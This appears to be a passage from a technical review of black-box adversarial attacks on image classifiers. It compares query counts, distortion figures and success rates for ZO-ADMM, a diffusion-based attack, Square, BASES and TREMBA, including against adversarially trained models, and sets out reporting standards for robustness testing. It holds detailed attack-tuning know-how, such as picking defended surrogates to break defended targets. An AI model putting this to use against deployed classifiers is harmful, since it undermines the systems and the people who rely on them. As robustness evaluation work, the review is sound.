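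p_victim(x) ∝ e^(−c f(x, t)) and p_distance(x) ∝ e^(−D(x − x0)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p_adv(x) = −c f(x, t) − D(x − x0) + constant.

The most probable image therefore minimises c f + D. Dividing by c gives f + γD with γ = 1/c, which is the general problem. The attacker needs queries to evaluate the victim distribution but not the distance distribution.

In the earlier example, the original image has a loss of 1.25, and a successful perturbation has a loss of 0 and a distortion of 0.2. With c = 1, their log probabilities differ by 1.05, so the successful image is e^1.05 ≈ 2.9 times as probable as the original. With c = 0.1, which corresponds to γ = 10, the successful image is slightly less probable than the original.

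A sampler needs a much heavier weight on distance than a minimiser does, because a random sample can be far from the most probable image. If D is the squared ℓ2 size and there is no loss term and no pixel limit, the most probable perturbation is 0. But the square of each number in a random sample averages 0.5, so a perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image would have an ℓ2 size of about 39.

Chen and colleagues take the product formula from a white-box attack that Andi Zhang and co-workers published in 2024. That attack replaces the simple distance with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at each step. An attacker can run this process backwards on a photograph to get a partly noisy version, which the model can then denoise to approximately rebuild the photograph. Each denoising step therefore moves the image towards the original, as a distortion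 term would, but it also favours changes that look natural.

The white-box version shifts every denoising step along the gradient of the target's loss. Chen and colleagues replace this gradient with updates from score-based queries. They use Stable Diffusion 2.0, which works on a compressed form of the image called a latent. Out of a schedule of 20 denoising steps, they run the original image back through the last five. The attacker then alternates between two kinds of update:

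The attacker queries the target up to Q times to find a change to the latent that makes the leading wrong class more probable. Each update can change each number in the latent by at most 0.1.

**Denoise.** The diffusion model removes some of the noise, with the name of the original class as its prompt. This takes no queries.

The attacker uses queries to update the latent once before the first denoising step and once after each of the five steps. With a limit of Q = 120 queries per update, an image takes at most 6 × 120 = 720 queries. If a candidate fools the target, the attacker stops querying until the next update, but the denoising continues and may restore the correct label.

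The denoising can overpower the queries, much as a large γ does. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the attack fooled the classifier from only 10 of 100 starting points because each denoising step pulled the sample back. Chen and colleagues then added the name of the leading wrong class to the prompt. This made the denoising move the samples towards that class, and all 100 attacks succeeded.

### Results of the diffusion attack

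Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with 1,000 ImageNet images on eleven ordinary classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, with lower values being better. The results below use a sign-based version of the random gradient estimate, which was the strongest of six query methods.

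| Attack | Queries per image, at most | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Diffusion attack, Q = 60 | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Diffusion attack, Q = 120 | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Q = 60, with a search over prompts | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Q = 120, with the wrong class in the prompt | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

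With 720 queries, the diffusion attack produced better images than the strongest transfer attack and lowered the classifiers' accuracy more. With 360 queries, its images were still better, but it lowered accuracy less than the transfer attack did.

The transfer attacks could probably have done better with a few queries. They built each example on one surrogate without querying the target, and Chen and colleagues averaged the results over the surrogates. An attacker with nine surrogates could make an example on each and try them all with nine queries, which should lower the target's accuracy more than the average example does. The comparison is fair to an attacker without surrogates, but it understates what an attacker with nine could achieve.

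FID is also a poor measure of how far each image moved. The average pixel error in the 720-query attack corresponds to a typical change of about 0.07 per number, which is more than the largest change that Ilyas and colleagues allowed anywhere in an image. Most of this change probably comes from the diffusion model copying the photograph imperfectly, not from the attack. When Chen and colleagues used SimBA, a query method that changes one number in the latent at a time, the classifiers kept 70.8% accuracy, but the typical change was still about 0.06.

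The diffusion attack doesn't limit the final change in pixel values, so it is a poor way to estimate the distance to the nearest failure. It is suited to testing whether natural-looking edits can fool a model.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the query method. With 720 queries, three methods that change the whole latent at once lowered it to 12–14%, while the Square Attack, which changes one region at a time, lowered it to 24.1%.

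Chen and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to alternate at all. In another version, the attacker spends all the queries on the noisy latent at the start and runs every remaining denoising step for each query. With 360 queries, this left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the alternating attack. But the alternating attack could change the latent by up to 0.1 six times, and this version only once. When they raised the single limit to 0.15, the two attacks were about equal, at 20.9% and 21.6%. The version without alternation had a slightly better FID but took 46.5 seconds per image instead of 10.3. Alternating therefore seems to save computing time more than queries.

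In one variant, the attacker searches over prompts, using about 60 queries per denoising step to test small changes to the numbers that represent the original prompt. The strongest method worked better without this search. It left 15.4% accuracy after 665 queries with the search, and 12.1% when it used a similar number on the latent alone. The search did help SimBA, lowering the remaining accuracy from 70.8% to 55.0%. Naming the wrong class in the prompt takes only one query per denoising step and lowered accuracy further, but it damaged the images more.

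A label-only attack on the same latents became less effective with more queries, leaving ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The extra queries had moved the images so close to the decision boundary that saving them as 8-bit files often restored the correct label. A tester should save and reload each image before counting it as a success.

### Which of these attacks come from ADMM

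None of these attacks gives the loss and the distortion separate copies of the perturbation and uses multipliers to make the copies agree. Neither Huang and Zhang nor Chen and colleagues cite the ADMM attacks. The other methods build on different query attacks: Hybrid Batch Attacks adds surrogates to AutoZOOM and NES, BASES adjusts one weight at a time as ZOO does, and DifAttack++ uses the NES update. BO-ZO-ADMM, by contrast, derives directly from the ADMM split.

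The diffusion attack is the closest to ADMM in structure, because it alternates between an update that uses queries and one that pulls the image back without them. But it has a single latent and no multiplier, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds whether or not the two updates have reached a balance. An attacker could instead replace the formula in ADMM's z-update with a denoiser and keep the multiplier. None of these studies tried that, and the convergence proofs for ADMM would apply only if the denoiser behaved like the proximal step of a suitable distortion term.

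## Reading query counts and distortion figures

ZO-ADMM reached its first success with about 96% fewer queries than ZOO on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The published counts support that percentage, but ZOO is a slow baseline. ZO-ADMM needed 29% fewer queries than the fastest competitor in the same study.

### The tests behind the figures

Zhao and colleagues took 200 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 200 from CIFAR-10. They attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong class, for a total of 1,800 targeted attacks per method and dataset. For ImageNet, they took 100 images and chose nine random target classes per image for the targeted attacks.

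None of the networks had a defence. The two small networks shared a design with four convolutional layers. One was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, and the other was 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network was a pretrained Inception-v3.

These are the results on the small datasets when the attacker sees probabilities. The white-box attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the transfer attack runs it on a surrogate model.

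| Attack | MNIST: success | ℓ2 size | Queries to first success | CIFAR-10: success | ℓ2 size | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 1.96 | – | 100% | 0.332 | – |
| Transfer | 30.6% | 4.55 | – | 8.5% | 3.85 | – |
| ZOO | 98.8% | 1.98 | 12,161 | 97.6% | 0.361 | 9,982 |
| ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 1.98 | 494 | 98.7% | 0.417 | 421 |

On MNIST, ZO-ADMM matched ZOO's distortion and nearly matched its success rate. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were 16% larger than ZOO's by ℓ2 and 26% larger than the white-box attack's, so some of the saving in queries may have come from allowing larger perturbations. BO-ADMM used far fewer queries, about 50, and produced far larger perturbations. The comparison with ZOO also depends on the measure, because ZO-ADMM's perturbations were smaller by ℓ1 (13.1 against 15.2).

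The transfer attack is a weak baseline. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, more than 60% of examples transferred on each of these datasets.

### How the baseline changes the percentage

On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues added two faster attacks to the comparison, NES and Bandits. NES is the query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Bandits extends it by using the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The "saving" columns show how many fewer queries ZO-ADMM needed than each attack.

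| Attack | Untargeted: success | Queries | Saving | Targeted: success | Queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | 94% | 78% | 2,110,000 | 99% |
| NES | 100% | 4,785 | 81% | 98% | 34,128 | 53% |
| Bandits | 94% | 1,259 | 29% | – | – | – |
| ZO-ADMM | 98% | 891 | – | 97% | 16,058 | – |

In untargeted tests, ZO-ADMM was 1.4 times as efficient as Bandits, so the factor of 18 in the first row does not apply to all earlier attacks.

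The 53% saving over NES also depends on how well NES performed in this test. NES averaged 18,797 queries in targeted ImageNet attacks by Suya and colleagues, and 10,276 to 14,418 in those by Huang and Zhang, under a tighter limit. ZO-ADMM's 16,058 is only 15% below the first figure and is above the others. The studies used different images and target classes, so we can't rank the attacks by these counts, but they suggest that 53% may overstate the saving.

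AutoZOOM is a more useful baseline for judging the ADMM split, because it uses random directions but estimates the gradient of the loss and the distortion together. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compared it with the ADMM attack on 500 images at the same ℓ2 distortion.

| Dataset | AutoZOOM queries | ZO-ADMM queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,821 | 562 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,639 | 492 | 70% |
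| ImageNet | 43,547 | 16,390 | 62% |

The comparison with AutoZOOM is the paper's best evidence that ZO-ADMM's advantage comes from more than its use of random directions. It doesn't isolate the effect of the split, since AutoZOOM also differs in searching a smaller space and using a single random direction per step until it first succeeds. Zhao and colleagues also don't give the distortion at which they compared the attacks or the version of AutoZOOM they ran.

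AutoZOOM may also have performed below its best. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it needed 85% fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and 84% fewer on CIFAR-10, short of the 93% that Tu and colleagues reported. With a 93% reduction, it would have needed about 850 queries on MNIST and 700 on CIFAR-10. ZO-ADMM would then have needed roughly a third fewer queries than AutoZOOM on MNIST and 30% fewer on CIFAR-10. The counts come from different images and stopping points, so this is only a rough check.

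Tuning can also favour one method. Zhao and colleagues set ZO-ADMM's weights separately for each dataset, without explaining how they chose them, but ran ZOO with its optimiser's default settings. The query counts exclude any queries they spent choosing those weights.

### First success and final distortion

The table for MNIST and CIFAR-10 lists the number of queries to the first successful attack alongside the final distortion, which was measured after the attack had shrunk the perturbation further. In the MNIST row, the first success came after 494 queries, but the ℓ2 distortion of 1.98 was reached later. The paper doesn't report how many queries ZO-ADMM used to reach its final distortion.

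The AutoZOOM comparison comes closer, because it counts the queries each attack needs to reach the same distortion. But ZO-ADMM needed only slightly more queries to reach that distortion than to first succeed, so the shared distortion was probably close to the one at first success, before ZO-ADMM had reduced it much.

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, separates finding a first successful example from refining it. After the first success, the attack can use more queries for each gradient estimate to refine the perturbation, and it returns the least distorted successful example. A tester can report the query count and distortion for such an attack both at first success and at the end.

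For label-only attacks on ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues counted queries until the attack reached the distortion that ZOO had at its first success. ZO-ADMM took 11,742 queries in untargeted attacks and 1.52 million in targeted ones. They report that this is 25% and 28% fewer than ZOO, but ZOO solves an easier problem because it uses the model's output probabilities. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues is a fairer comparison. It took 1.89 million queries in targeted attacks, and ZO-ADMM took 20% fewer. ZO-ADMM also used about a third fewer queries than the boundary attack at nearly the same ℓ2 distortion, and its success rate was 93%, compared with 85% for the boundary attack.

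The main ImageNet results include no distortions at all. An appendix gives them for targeted attacks in which the attacker sees probabilities:

| Attack | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,251 | 4.8 | 0.049 |
| ZO-ADMM | 785 | 3.5 | 0.039 |

ZO-ADMM's perturbations were 37% smaller by ℓ1 and 27% smaller by ℓ2, as one would expect from an attack with a distortion term.

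### Attacks that never succeed

A failed attack has no first success, so anyone averaging the number of queries to first success must either leave it out or give it an invented value. Zhao and colleagues do not say which they did, and they do not state a query limit.

Counting the queries spent on failed attacks can widen or narrow the gap between two methods. Suppose the averages cover only successful attacks. If every untargeted ImageNet attack could use up to 10,000 queries, including failures would give ZO-ADMM 1,095 queries per success and Bandits 1,897, so ZO-ADMM's saving would grow from 29% to 42%. If targeted attacks could use up to a million queries, ZO-ADMM would need 46,986 per success and NES 54,536, so the saving would shrink from 53% to 14% because ZO-ADMM failed slightly more often.

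Leaving failures out of the average query count can make a worse attack look better. For example, attack A might break four images with 100, 100, 100 and 5,000 queries, while attack B needs 200 for each of the first three and never breaks the fourth. A is better on every image, but its average is 1,325 and B's is 200. A tester can avoid this by comparing the attacks only on images that both broke, or by plotting the share of images broken against the number of queries.

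Small differences in success rates mean little in these tests. In the untargeted ImageNet attacks, Bandits failed on six images and ZO-ADMM on two, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The 1,800 attacks on each small dataset use only 200 images, so they are not independent trials. On MNIST, ZO-ADMM with squared ℓ2 distortion succeeded 98.3% of the time in the main results but 100% in the comparison of distortion measures.

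### What the success rate says about the model

With ε set to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack could count as successful with a perturbation of any size. The largest pixel change in each MNIST image averaged 0.51, about half the distance from black to white. A tester can't use a 98.3% success rate and this average to work out how often the model fails when no pixel changes by more than 0.3.

A targeted success rate also understates the share of images an attacker can get misclassified. On CIFAR-10, 98.7% of the 1,800 attacks succeeded, so 23 or 24 failed. Each of the 200 images faced nine attacks, one per target class, so at most two images could have resisted all nine.

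Because the CIFAR-10 network is 80% accurate, the result is limited evidence about better models. Zhao and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly, so the success rate excludes the 20% that it misclassifies without an attack. Many of the correctly classified images are probably also close to a decision boundary, and attacking a more accurate network might take more queries or larger perturbations.

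### A tenfold discrepancy

Zhao and colleagues give two sets of query counts for what appear to be the same targeted ImageNet attacks. The main results list 34,128 queries for NES and 16,058 for ZO-ADMM. The appendix that gives the distortions lists 3.4 × 10⁵ and 1.6 × 10⁵, about ten times as many, with the same success rates. The paper does not explain the difference.

The appendix might count queries to the final distortion instead of to the first success, but this is unlikely to explain why both counts are ten times higher there. It would have to raise both by the same factor, even though NES has no distortion term to keep reducing. The label-only count for ZO-ADMM is also almost the same in both places, at about 1.5 million.

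A wrong exponent in the appendix is more likely. The AutoZOOM comparison lists 16,390 queries for ZO-ADMM on ImageNet, close to the smaller figure. The conference version by Zhao and colleagues also plots ImageNet distortion against queries on an axis that ends at 30,000, and reports success within "tens of thousands of queries".

The main results and the appendix both give a 53% saving over NES, but their query counts differ about tenfold. At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand queries, an average attack would cost $39 by the main results and $384 by the appendix. Anyone who cites the count should use the main results' figure of 16,058 and mention the discrepancy.

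### Comparing results from different papers

Mahmood and colleagues surveyed 20 black-box attacks in 2021 and observed that new attack papers often do not compare their methods with other recent ones. They proposed a framework for deciding when published success rates are comparable, based on the threat model behind each rate, which covers what the attacker can see and do and what counts as a success. They collected the results reported in the original papers and did not rerun ZO-ADMM.

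Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same kind of feedback, the same goal (targeted or untargeted), the same measure and limit for distortion, and the same query limit. The images and the model should match too. Two query counts are comparable only if the counting also stops at the same event.

Mahmood and colleagues write that SurFree, a label-only attack from 2020, can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. ZO-ADMM's label-only count for untargeted ImageNet attacks is 11,742. The 23-fold difference doesn't measure relative efficiency, because ZO-ADMM's count runs until the perturbation is as small as ZOO's.

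Summaries can introduce errors, so it is safer to take figures from the original paper. For example, the survey lists ZO-ADMM as using fewer queries than BO-ADMM, but BO-ADMM reached its first success with about a ninth as many queries as ZO-ADMM.

### Later attacks

The Square Attack, published four months after ZO-ADMM, does not estimate gradients. In the ℓ∞ version, as Mahmood and colleagues describe it, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by ε. At each step, the attacker changes a square at a random position, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Each attempt takes one query, compared with 21 for a step of ZO-ADMM.

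On ImageNet, the Square Attack failed less often and used far fewer queries than several other attacks, including Bandits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its success rate was similar to that of a white-box attack. Mahmood and colleagues do not name ZO-ADMM among the attacks that the Square Attack beat. ZO-ADMM also beat Bandits, but in different tests, so these results can't show whether it needs fewer queries than the Square Attack.

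The two attacks also produce different kinds of perturbation. If the Square Attack changed every pixel value in an Inception-v3 image by 0.05, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm would be more than seven times ZO-ADMM's average of 3.5. The Square Attack therefore suits tests with a fixed ℓ∞ limit, and ZO-ADMM suits searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation.

ZO-NGD, a 2020 attack from some of the same researchers as ZO-ADMM, also drops the distortion term and keeps only the limit ε. It uses queries to estimate both the gradient of the loss and how the model's probabilities respond to changes in the image, and adjusts each step accordingly. According to Mahmood and colleagues, ZO-NGD needed fewer queries than ZOO, Bandits and NES. They mention no comparison with ZO-ADMM.

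A recent comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on the difficulty of the test. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) studies a method that moves a group of candidate images towards their weighted average. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−αf), so a lower loss f gives it more influence. With α = 1 and losses of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each candidate also moves at random, by more the farther it is from the average.

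In tests by Roith and colleagues, this method beat comparable ones, including NES, in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. It was the worst method tested in targeted attacks on ImageNet, which are harder. An attack that outperforms others on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor choice for a larger model. Roith and colleagues focus on methods that use groups of candidates, so their study does not show how ZO-ADMM would rank.

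The best way to compare attacks is to run them all on the same images and models with the same limits. BlackboxBench, a shared benchmark, covers 59 attacks. A tester comparing ZO-ADMM with them should run it under the benchmark's conditions instead of copying the attack's 2019 figures.

### What a usable result must state

- **Model:** its accuracy on unaltered images, and any defence.
- **Feedback:** whether each query returns all probabilities, some of them or only a label, and whether the attacker also has surrogate models.
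- **Goal:** targeted or untargeted, and how the tester chose the target classes.
- **Images:** how many, how the tester selected them, and how many attacks each one received.
- **Distortion:** the measure, its scale, any hard limit, and the size of the perturbation when the query count stopped.
- **Queries:** the limit per attack, the event that stops the count, and whether the total includes failed attacks and trial runs for choosing settings.
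- **Spread:** the median as well as the mean, and the success rate at several query limits.
- **Baselines:** at least one strong recent attack, with its settings and the effort spent on tuning it.
- **Final check:** whether the saved image, with ordinary pixel values, still fools the model.

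## Results against adversarially trained models

Zhao and colleagues tested their ADMM attacks only on undefended models, and later work does not appear to have tested them on defended ones. The survey by Mahmood and Rathbun repeats the original figures, and a large recent comparison of black-box attacks on defended models omits ZO-ADMM. The evidence therefore has to come from related attacks, almost all of which replace the distortion term with a hard limit on distortion.

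### What the training does to the two terms

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by attacking it while it learns. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs a short white-box attack within a limit ε, then adjusts the model's weights w so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. In symbols, the trainer tries to

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(w; x + δ, correct class) ].

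Adversarial training doesn't change the formula for the distortion D. But it makes the queried loss f fall more slowly as the perturbation grows, so an attacker needs more distortion to reach the same loss.

Suppose the queried loss is 1.25 at the original image, changes linearly with the pixel values, and must fall below zero for the attack to succeed. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best perturbation changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Let ε be 4/255. If the slopes add up to 200, the loss can fall by 3.1, and the attack can succeed. If adversarial training reduces the sum to 50, the loss can fall by only 0.78, to 0.47. No permitted perturbation lowers it further, so the attack fails regardless of the number of queries.

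An attack with a distortion term can also fail because the distortion weight γ is too high. In an earlier example, the smallest successful perturbation had a squared ℓ2 size of 0.2, and the attack worked if γ was below 3.125. If the slopes are a quarter as steep, the smallest successful perturbation is four times as long, so its squared size is 16 times as large, or 3.2. The highest workable γ falls by the same factor, to about 0.2. With γ = 1, the value that Zhao and colleagues used on MNIST, the attack would stop at a loss of about 1.0, and the model would look far more robust than it is. A tester who moves ZO-ADMM from an ordinary model to a defended one therefore has to choose γ again.

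The attack would also slow down. ZO-ADMM's steps are proportional to the estimated slope, so with a quarter of the slope, each step is a quarter as long, and the attack has to travel four times as far. Even without the effect of the distortion term, that would take 16 times as many rounds unless the tester changes the step settings. NES uses only the sign of each slope, so its steps don't shrink.

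When ε is set to 1, as in ZO-ADMM's MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, a defence might increase the final distortion but barely change the success rate.

### Black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one trained ordinarily and one with standard adversarial training. They then attacked a wider set of models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. The strongest of these models was Swin-L, a large vision transformer built using adversarial training, extensive pretraining and data augmentation. All the attacks were untargeted, used 5,000 ImageNet images and could change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

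The table gives success rates for the four attacks that use queries. BASES searches over mixtures of surrogates, and TREMBA searches the inputs of a generator trained on surrogates. Square and SignFlip use no surrogates, and SignFlip receives only labels. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, shows how often an attacker who knows much more about the model can succeed.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
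|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| SignFlip | at most 40% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square | over 40% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

BASES and TREMBA succeeded on more than four-fifths of the images against the ordinary network, but on almost none against the adversarially trained one. Pure transfer attacks did no better. The success rate of the strongest, LGV, fell from 90% to either 1.3% or 2.9%, as the paper's tables give different figures.

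Differences in query budget don't explain the ranking. Square and SignFlip had 1,000 queries per image and TREMBA had about 4,000, yet Square succeeded on more than four times as many images as TREMBA against the defended ResNet-50. BASES is harder to compare because the paper lists 2,000 model calls for it, a figure that multiplies 20 weight updates by ten surrogates and ten steps on each. Nearly all of those calls therefore went to local surrogates, and the target probably received about 40 queries per image.

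### No solution, or a failed search?

AutoAttack helps to separate the two reasons for failure. Out of 100 typical images on the defended ResNet-50, AutoAttack breaks about 44 and Square breaks 16. The 56 or so that AutoAttack fails on may have no adversarial example within the limit. If AutoAttack also breaks the 16 that Square does, then Square missed an adversarial example for about 28 images.

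On Swin-L, AutoAttack breaks 26 images in 100 and Square breaks about 9. Square finds roughly a third of the known failures on each model, while BASES finds about one in 15 on the ResNet-50 and one in 20 on Swin-L. So a low black-box success rate on a defended model is weak evidence that the model has few failures. A tester who can run a white-box attack should report its result next to the black-box result.

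The AutoAttack figures are themselves only lower limits on how many images can be broken. A better attack might break some of the remaining 56, and these tests don't prove that any of them is safe.

White-box robustness still predicts black-box robustness fairly well. Square succeeded on 15% to 21% of images against three networks with standard adversarial training, and on 8.6% to 8.9% against four larger networks that shared Swin-L's training method. Size and architecture made little difference to Square's success rate within the second group.

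The one exception to this pattern is a defence that combines a defended Swin-L with a ConvNeXtV2 network. AutoAttack broke slightly fewer images on it than on Swin-L alone (25.5%), but BASES broke 4.77%, almost four times its rate on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the combination inherits a weakness from the undefended ConvNeXtV2, which resembles the ordinary surrogates that BASES used.

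### An unclear figure for Square

Square's exact success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 is uncertain. RobustBlack says in a summary that adversarial training cut it from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16% is the rate on the defended model at 4/255, so the 79% should be the rate on the ordinary model at the same limit. But in the main text, 79% appears only in the description of raising the limit to 16/255 and doubling the queries, where it could even be the rate on the defended model.

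The appendix doesn't resolve this, because its tables for larger limits omit Square. The paper says that TREMBA was the only attack to rise above 30% on the defended model at very large limits. That would be false if Square had reached 79% there, though the remark may not cover Square. The first reading seems more likely, but the safest figure for the ordinary model at 4/255 is "over 40%", which the paper gives for every attack except SignFlip and one other.

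If the first reading is right, adversarial training removed about four-fifths of Square's successes at a fixed limit. If the 79% was measured on the defended model, that model loses most of its protection against Square when the limit is four times as large.

### More queries or a larger limit

For BASES and TREMBA the appendix does give results at larger limits. The last column doubles the number of queries at the largest limit.

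| Target and attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, doubled queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, BASES | 81.08% | 96.06% | 99.56% | 99.66% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA | 89.56% | 99.45% | 99.84% | 99.90% |
| Defended ResNet-50, BASES | 2.83% | 5.09% | 13.76% | 14.05% |
| Defended ResNet-50, TREMBA | 3.56% | 9.52% | 32.67% | 37.78% |
| Swin-L, BASES | 1.26% | 2.18% | 4.79% | 4.99% |
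| Swin-L, TREMBA | 1.25% | 4.02% | 16.41% | 20.46% |

Raising the distortion limit helped much more than allowing extra queries. On the defended ResNet-50, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 raised TREMBA's success rate from 3.56% to 9.52%. In a separate test at 4/255, allowing four times as many queries, about 16,000 per image, raised it only to 5.24%.

Doubling the queries barely helped BASES, which can only reweight its surrogates. Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible overall, but TREMBA's success rate rose by five percentage points on the defended ResNet-50 and by four on Swin-L, where it succeeded on a quarter more images than before. Its search was evidently still finding solutions when it reached the original query limit.

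They also report that quadrupling the budget for BASES at 4/255 lowered its rate slightly, to 2.56%. The extra budget went into white-box steps on the surrogates, so the result is little evidence about the effect of more queries. The rate may have fallen because the extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to surrogates that poorly resemble the target.

Each row of the table also roughly shows how far images are from being misclassified. On the defended ResNet-50, at least 3.56% of images have an adversarial example within 4/255, and at least 32.67% have one within 16/255. An attack that minimises distortion, such as ZO-ADMM, would instead give a distance for each image it successfully attacks. However, ZO-ADMM usually minimises ℓ2 distortion, whereas RobustBlack's limits are in ℓ∞.

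### Matching the surrogates to the target

BASES and TREMBA fail on defended models partly because their surrogates are ordinary networks that were not adversarially trained. Ordinary networks rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation can change. Adversarially trained networks ignore many of these patterns, so changing them has little effect. As a result, no mixture of ordinary surrogates is likely to give a useful attack direction.

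Djilani and colleagues tested this by repeating the attacks with defended surrogates. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly varies the connections inside one surrogate. It gives the cleanest comparison because its ordinary and defended surrogates had the same architecture.

| Attack and surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST, ordinary | 49.36% | 1.13% | 0.53% |
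| GHOST, defended | 17.95% | 14.15% | 8.16% |
| BASES, ordinary | 81.08% | 2.36% | 1.26% |
| BASES, defended | 17.94% | 11.95% | 12.55% |
| TREMBA, ordinary | 89.56% | 4.06% | 1.25% |
| TREMBA, defended | 67.54% | 10.58% | 4.40% |
| Square, no surrogates | over 40% | 20.58% | 8.65% |

With defended surrogates, BASES succeeded on ten times as many images against Swin-L, but its success rate on the ordinary network fell from 81% to 18%. Some of that fall may be due to having fewer surrogates. The ordinary set had ten, while the defended set seems to have had only two, which leaves BASES a single weight to adjust. But GHOST used one surrogate throughout and showed the same trade-off, so how the surrogates are trained also matters.

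The 12.55% on Swin-L also assumes a well-informed attacker, since one of the defended surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target from the same developers. But BASES did almost as well (12.02%) on ConvNeXt-L, which has a different architecture from Swin-L but the same kind of training, so sharing the target's architecture seems to matter less than sharing its training.

The results for the combined defence fit this explanation too. BASES did much better against it than against Swin-L when using ordinary surrogates, but that advantage disappeared with defended surrogates. BASES then succeeded on 11.77% of images against the combined defence.

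Djilani and colleagues also compared the loss gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. Defended targets had gradients closer to those of defended surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures. They report that BlackboxBench, which covers ordinary and adversarially trained models, had already shown that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same kind of training.

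Square does not require choosing surrogates. On ResNet-18 it beat every surrogate attack in the table. On Swin-L, BASES with defended surrogates did better, and GHOST almost matched Square even though GHOST queries the target only to check the finished image. A tester with suitable surrogates can run both Square and BASES and count an image as broken if either succeeds. On Swin-L, the combined success rate would be between 12.55% and 21.20%, depending on how many images both attacks break. Even the upper figure is below AutoAttack's 25.98%.

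### Starting query attacks from defended surrogates

Suya and colleagues had already found the same mismatch in 2019, when they started AutoZOOM and NES from adversarial examples made on surrogate models. Their defended targets were two widely used adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The attacks were untargeted, with at most 4,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

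| Defended target and starting point | AutoZOOM: success | Queries per success | NES: success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original image | 7.5% | 50,102 | 4.7% | 83,881 |
| MNIST, ordinary surrogates | 7.5% | 49,776 | 5.5% | 69,275 |
| CIFAR-10, original image | 64.3% | 2,632 | 38.1% | 7,371 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogates | 65.3% | 2,532 | 38.0% | 7,317 |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogates | 68.7% | about 2,090 | 45.2% | about 5,000 |

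Against undefended models, starting from an adversarial example made on a surrogate cut AutoZOOM's queries by more than three-quarters on both datasets. Against adversarially trained models, starting from an undefended surrogate's example saved less than 4% of queries, except for NES on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, using defended surrogates raised the share of examples that transferred directly from 10.1% to 40.7%, and increased the query savings to 20% for AutoZOOM and 32% for NES.

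The success rates on the two datasets differ greatly, and one likely reason is the limit on the size of the changes. The MNIST network was trained against changes of up to 0.3, the same limit as in the test. The CIFAR-10 network was trained against changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), but the test allowed changes of up to 0.05.

On MNIST, few adversarial examples seem to exist within the distortion limit. Even the best white-box attacks left that network with over 88% accuracy at the same limit, so they broke fewer than 12% of images. AutoZOOM broke 7.5%, well over half as many. Black-box attacks came much closer to the white-box result here than Square did on ImageNet, perhaps because an MNIST image has only 784 pixel values to search.

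The query counts mostly reflect the limit of 4,000 queries per image. In the MNIST attack from the original image, 92.5% of images used up all their queries without success. Excluding those queries lowers the count from the reported 50,102 per success to roughly 700. Doubling the limit without any further successes would almost double the reported count, even though the successful attacks would be no harder.

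Failed attacks also make it hard to see much of the benefit of defended surrogates on CIFAR-10. With these surrogates, AutoZOOM used about 2,090 queries per success, but about 1,820 of those were spent on failed attacks. The queries spent on successful attacks fell by about a third, from roughly 410 to 270 per success.

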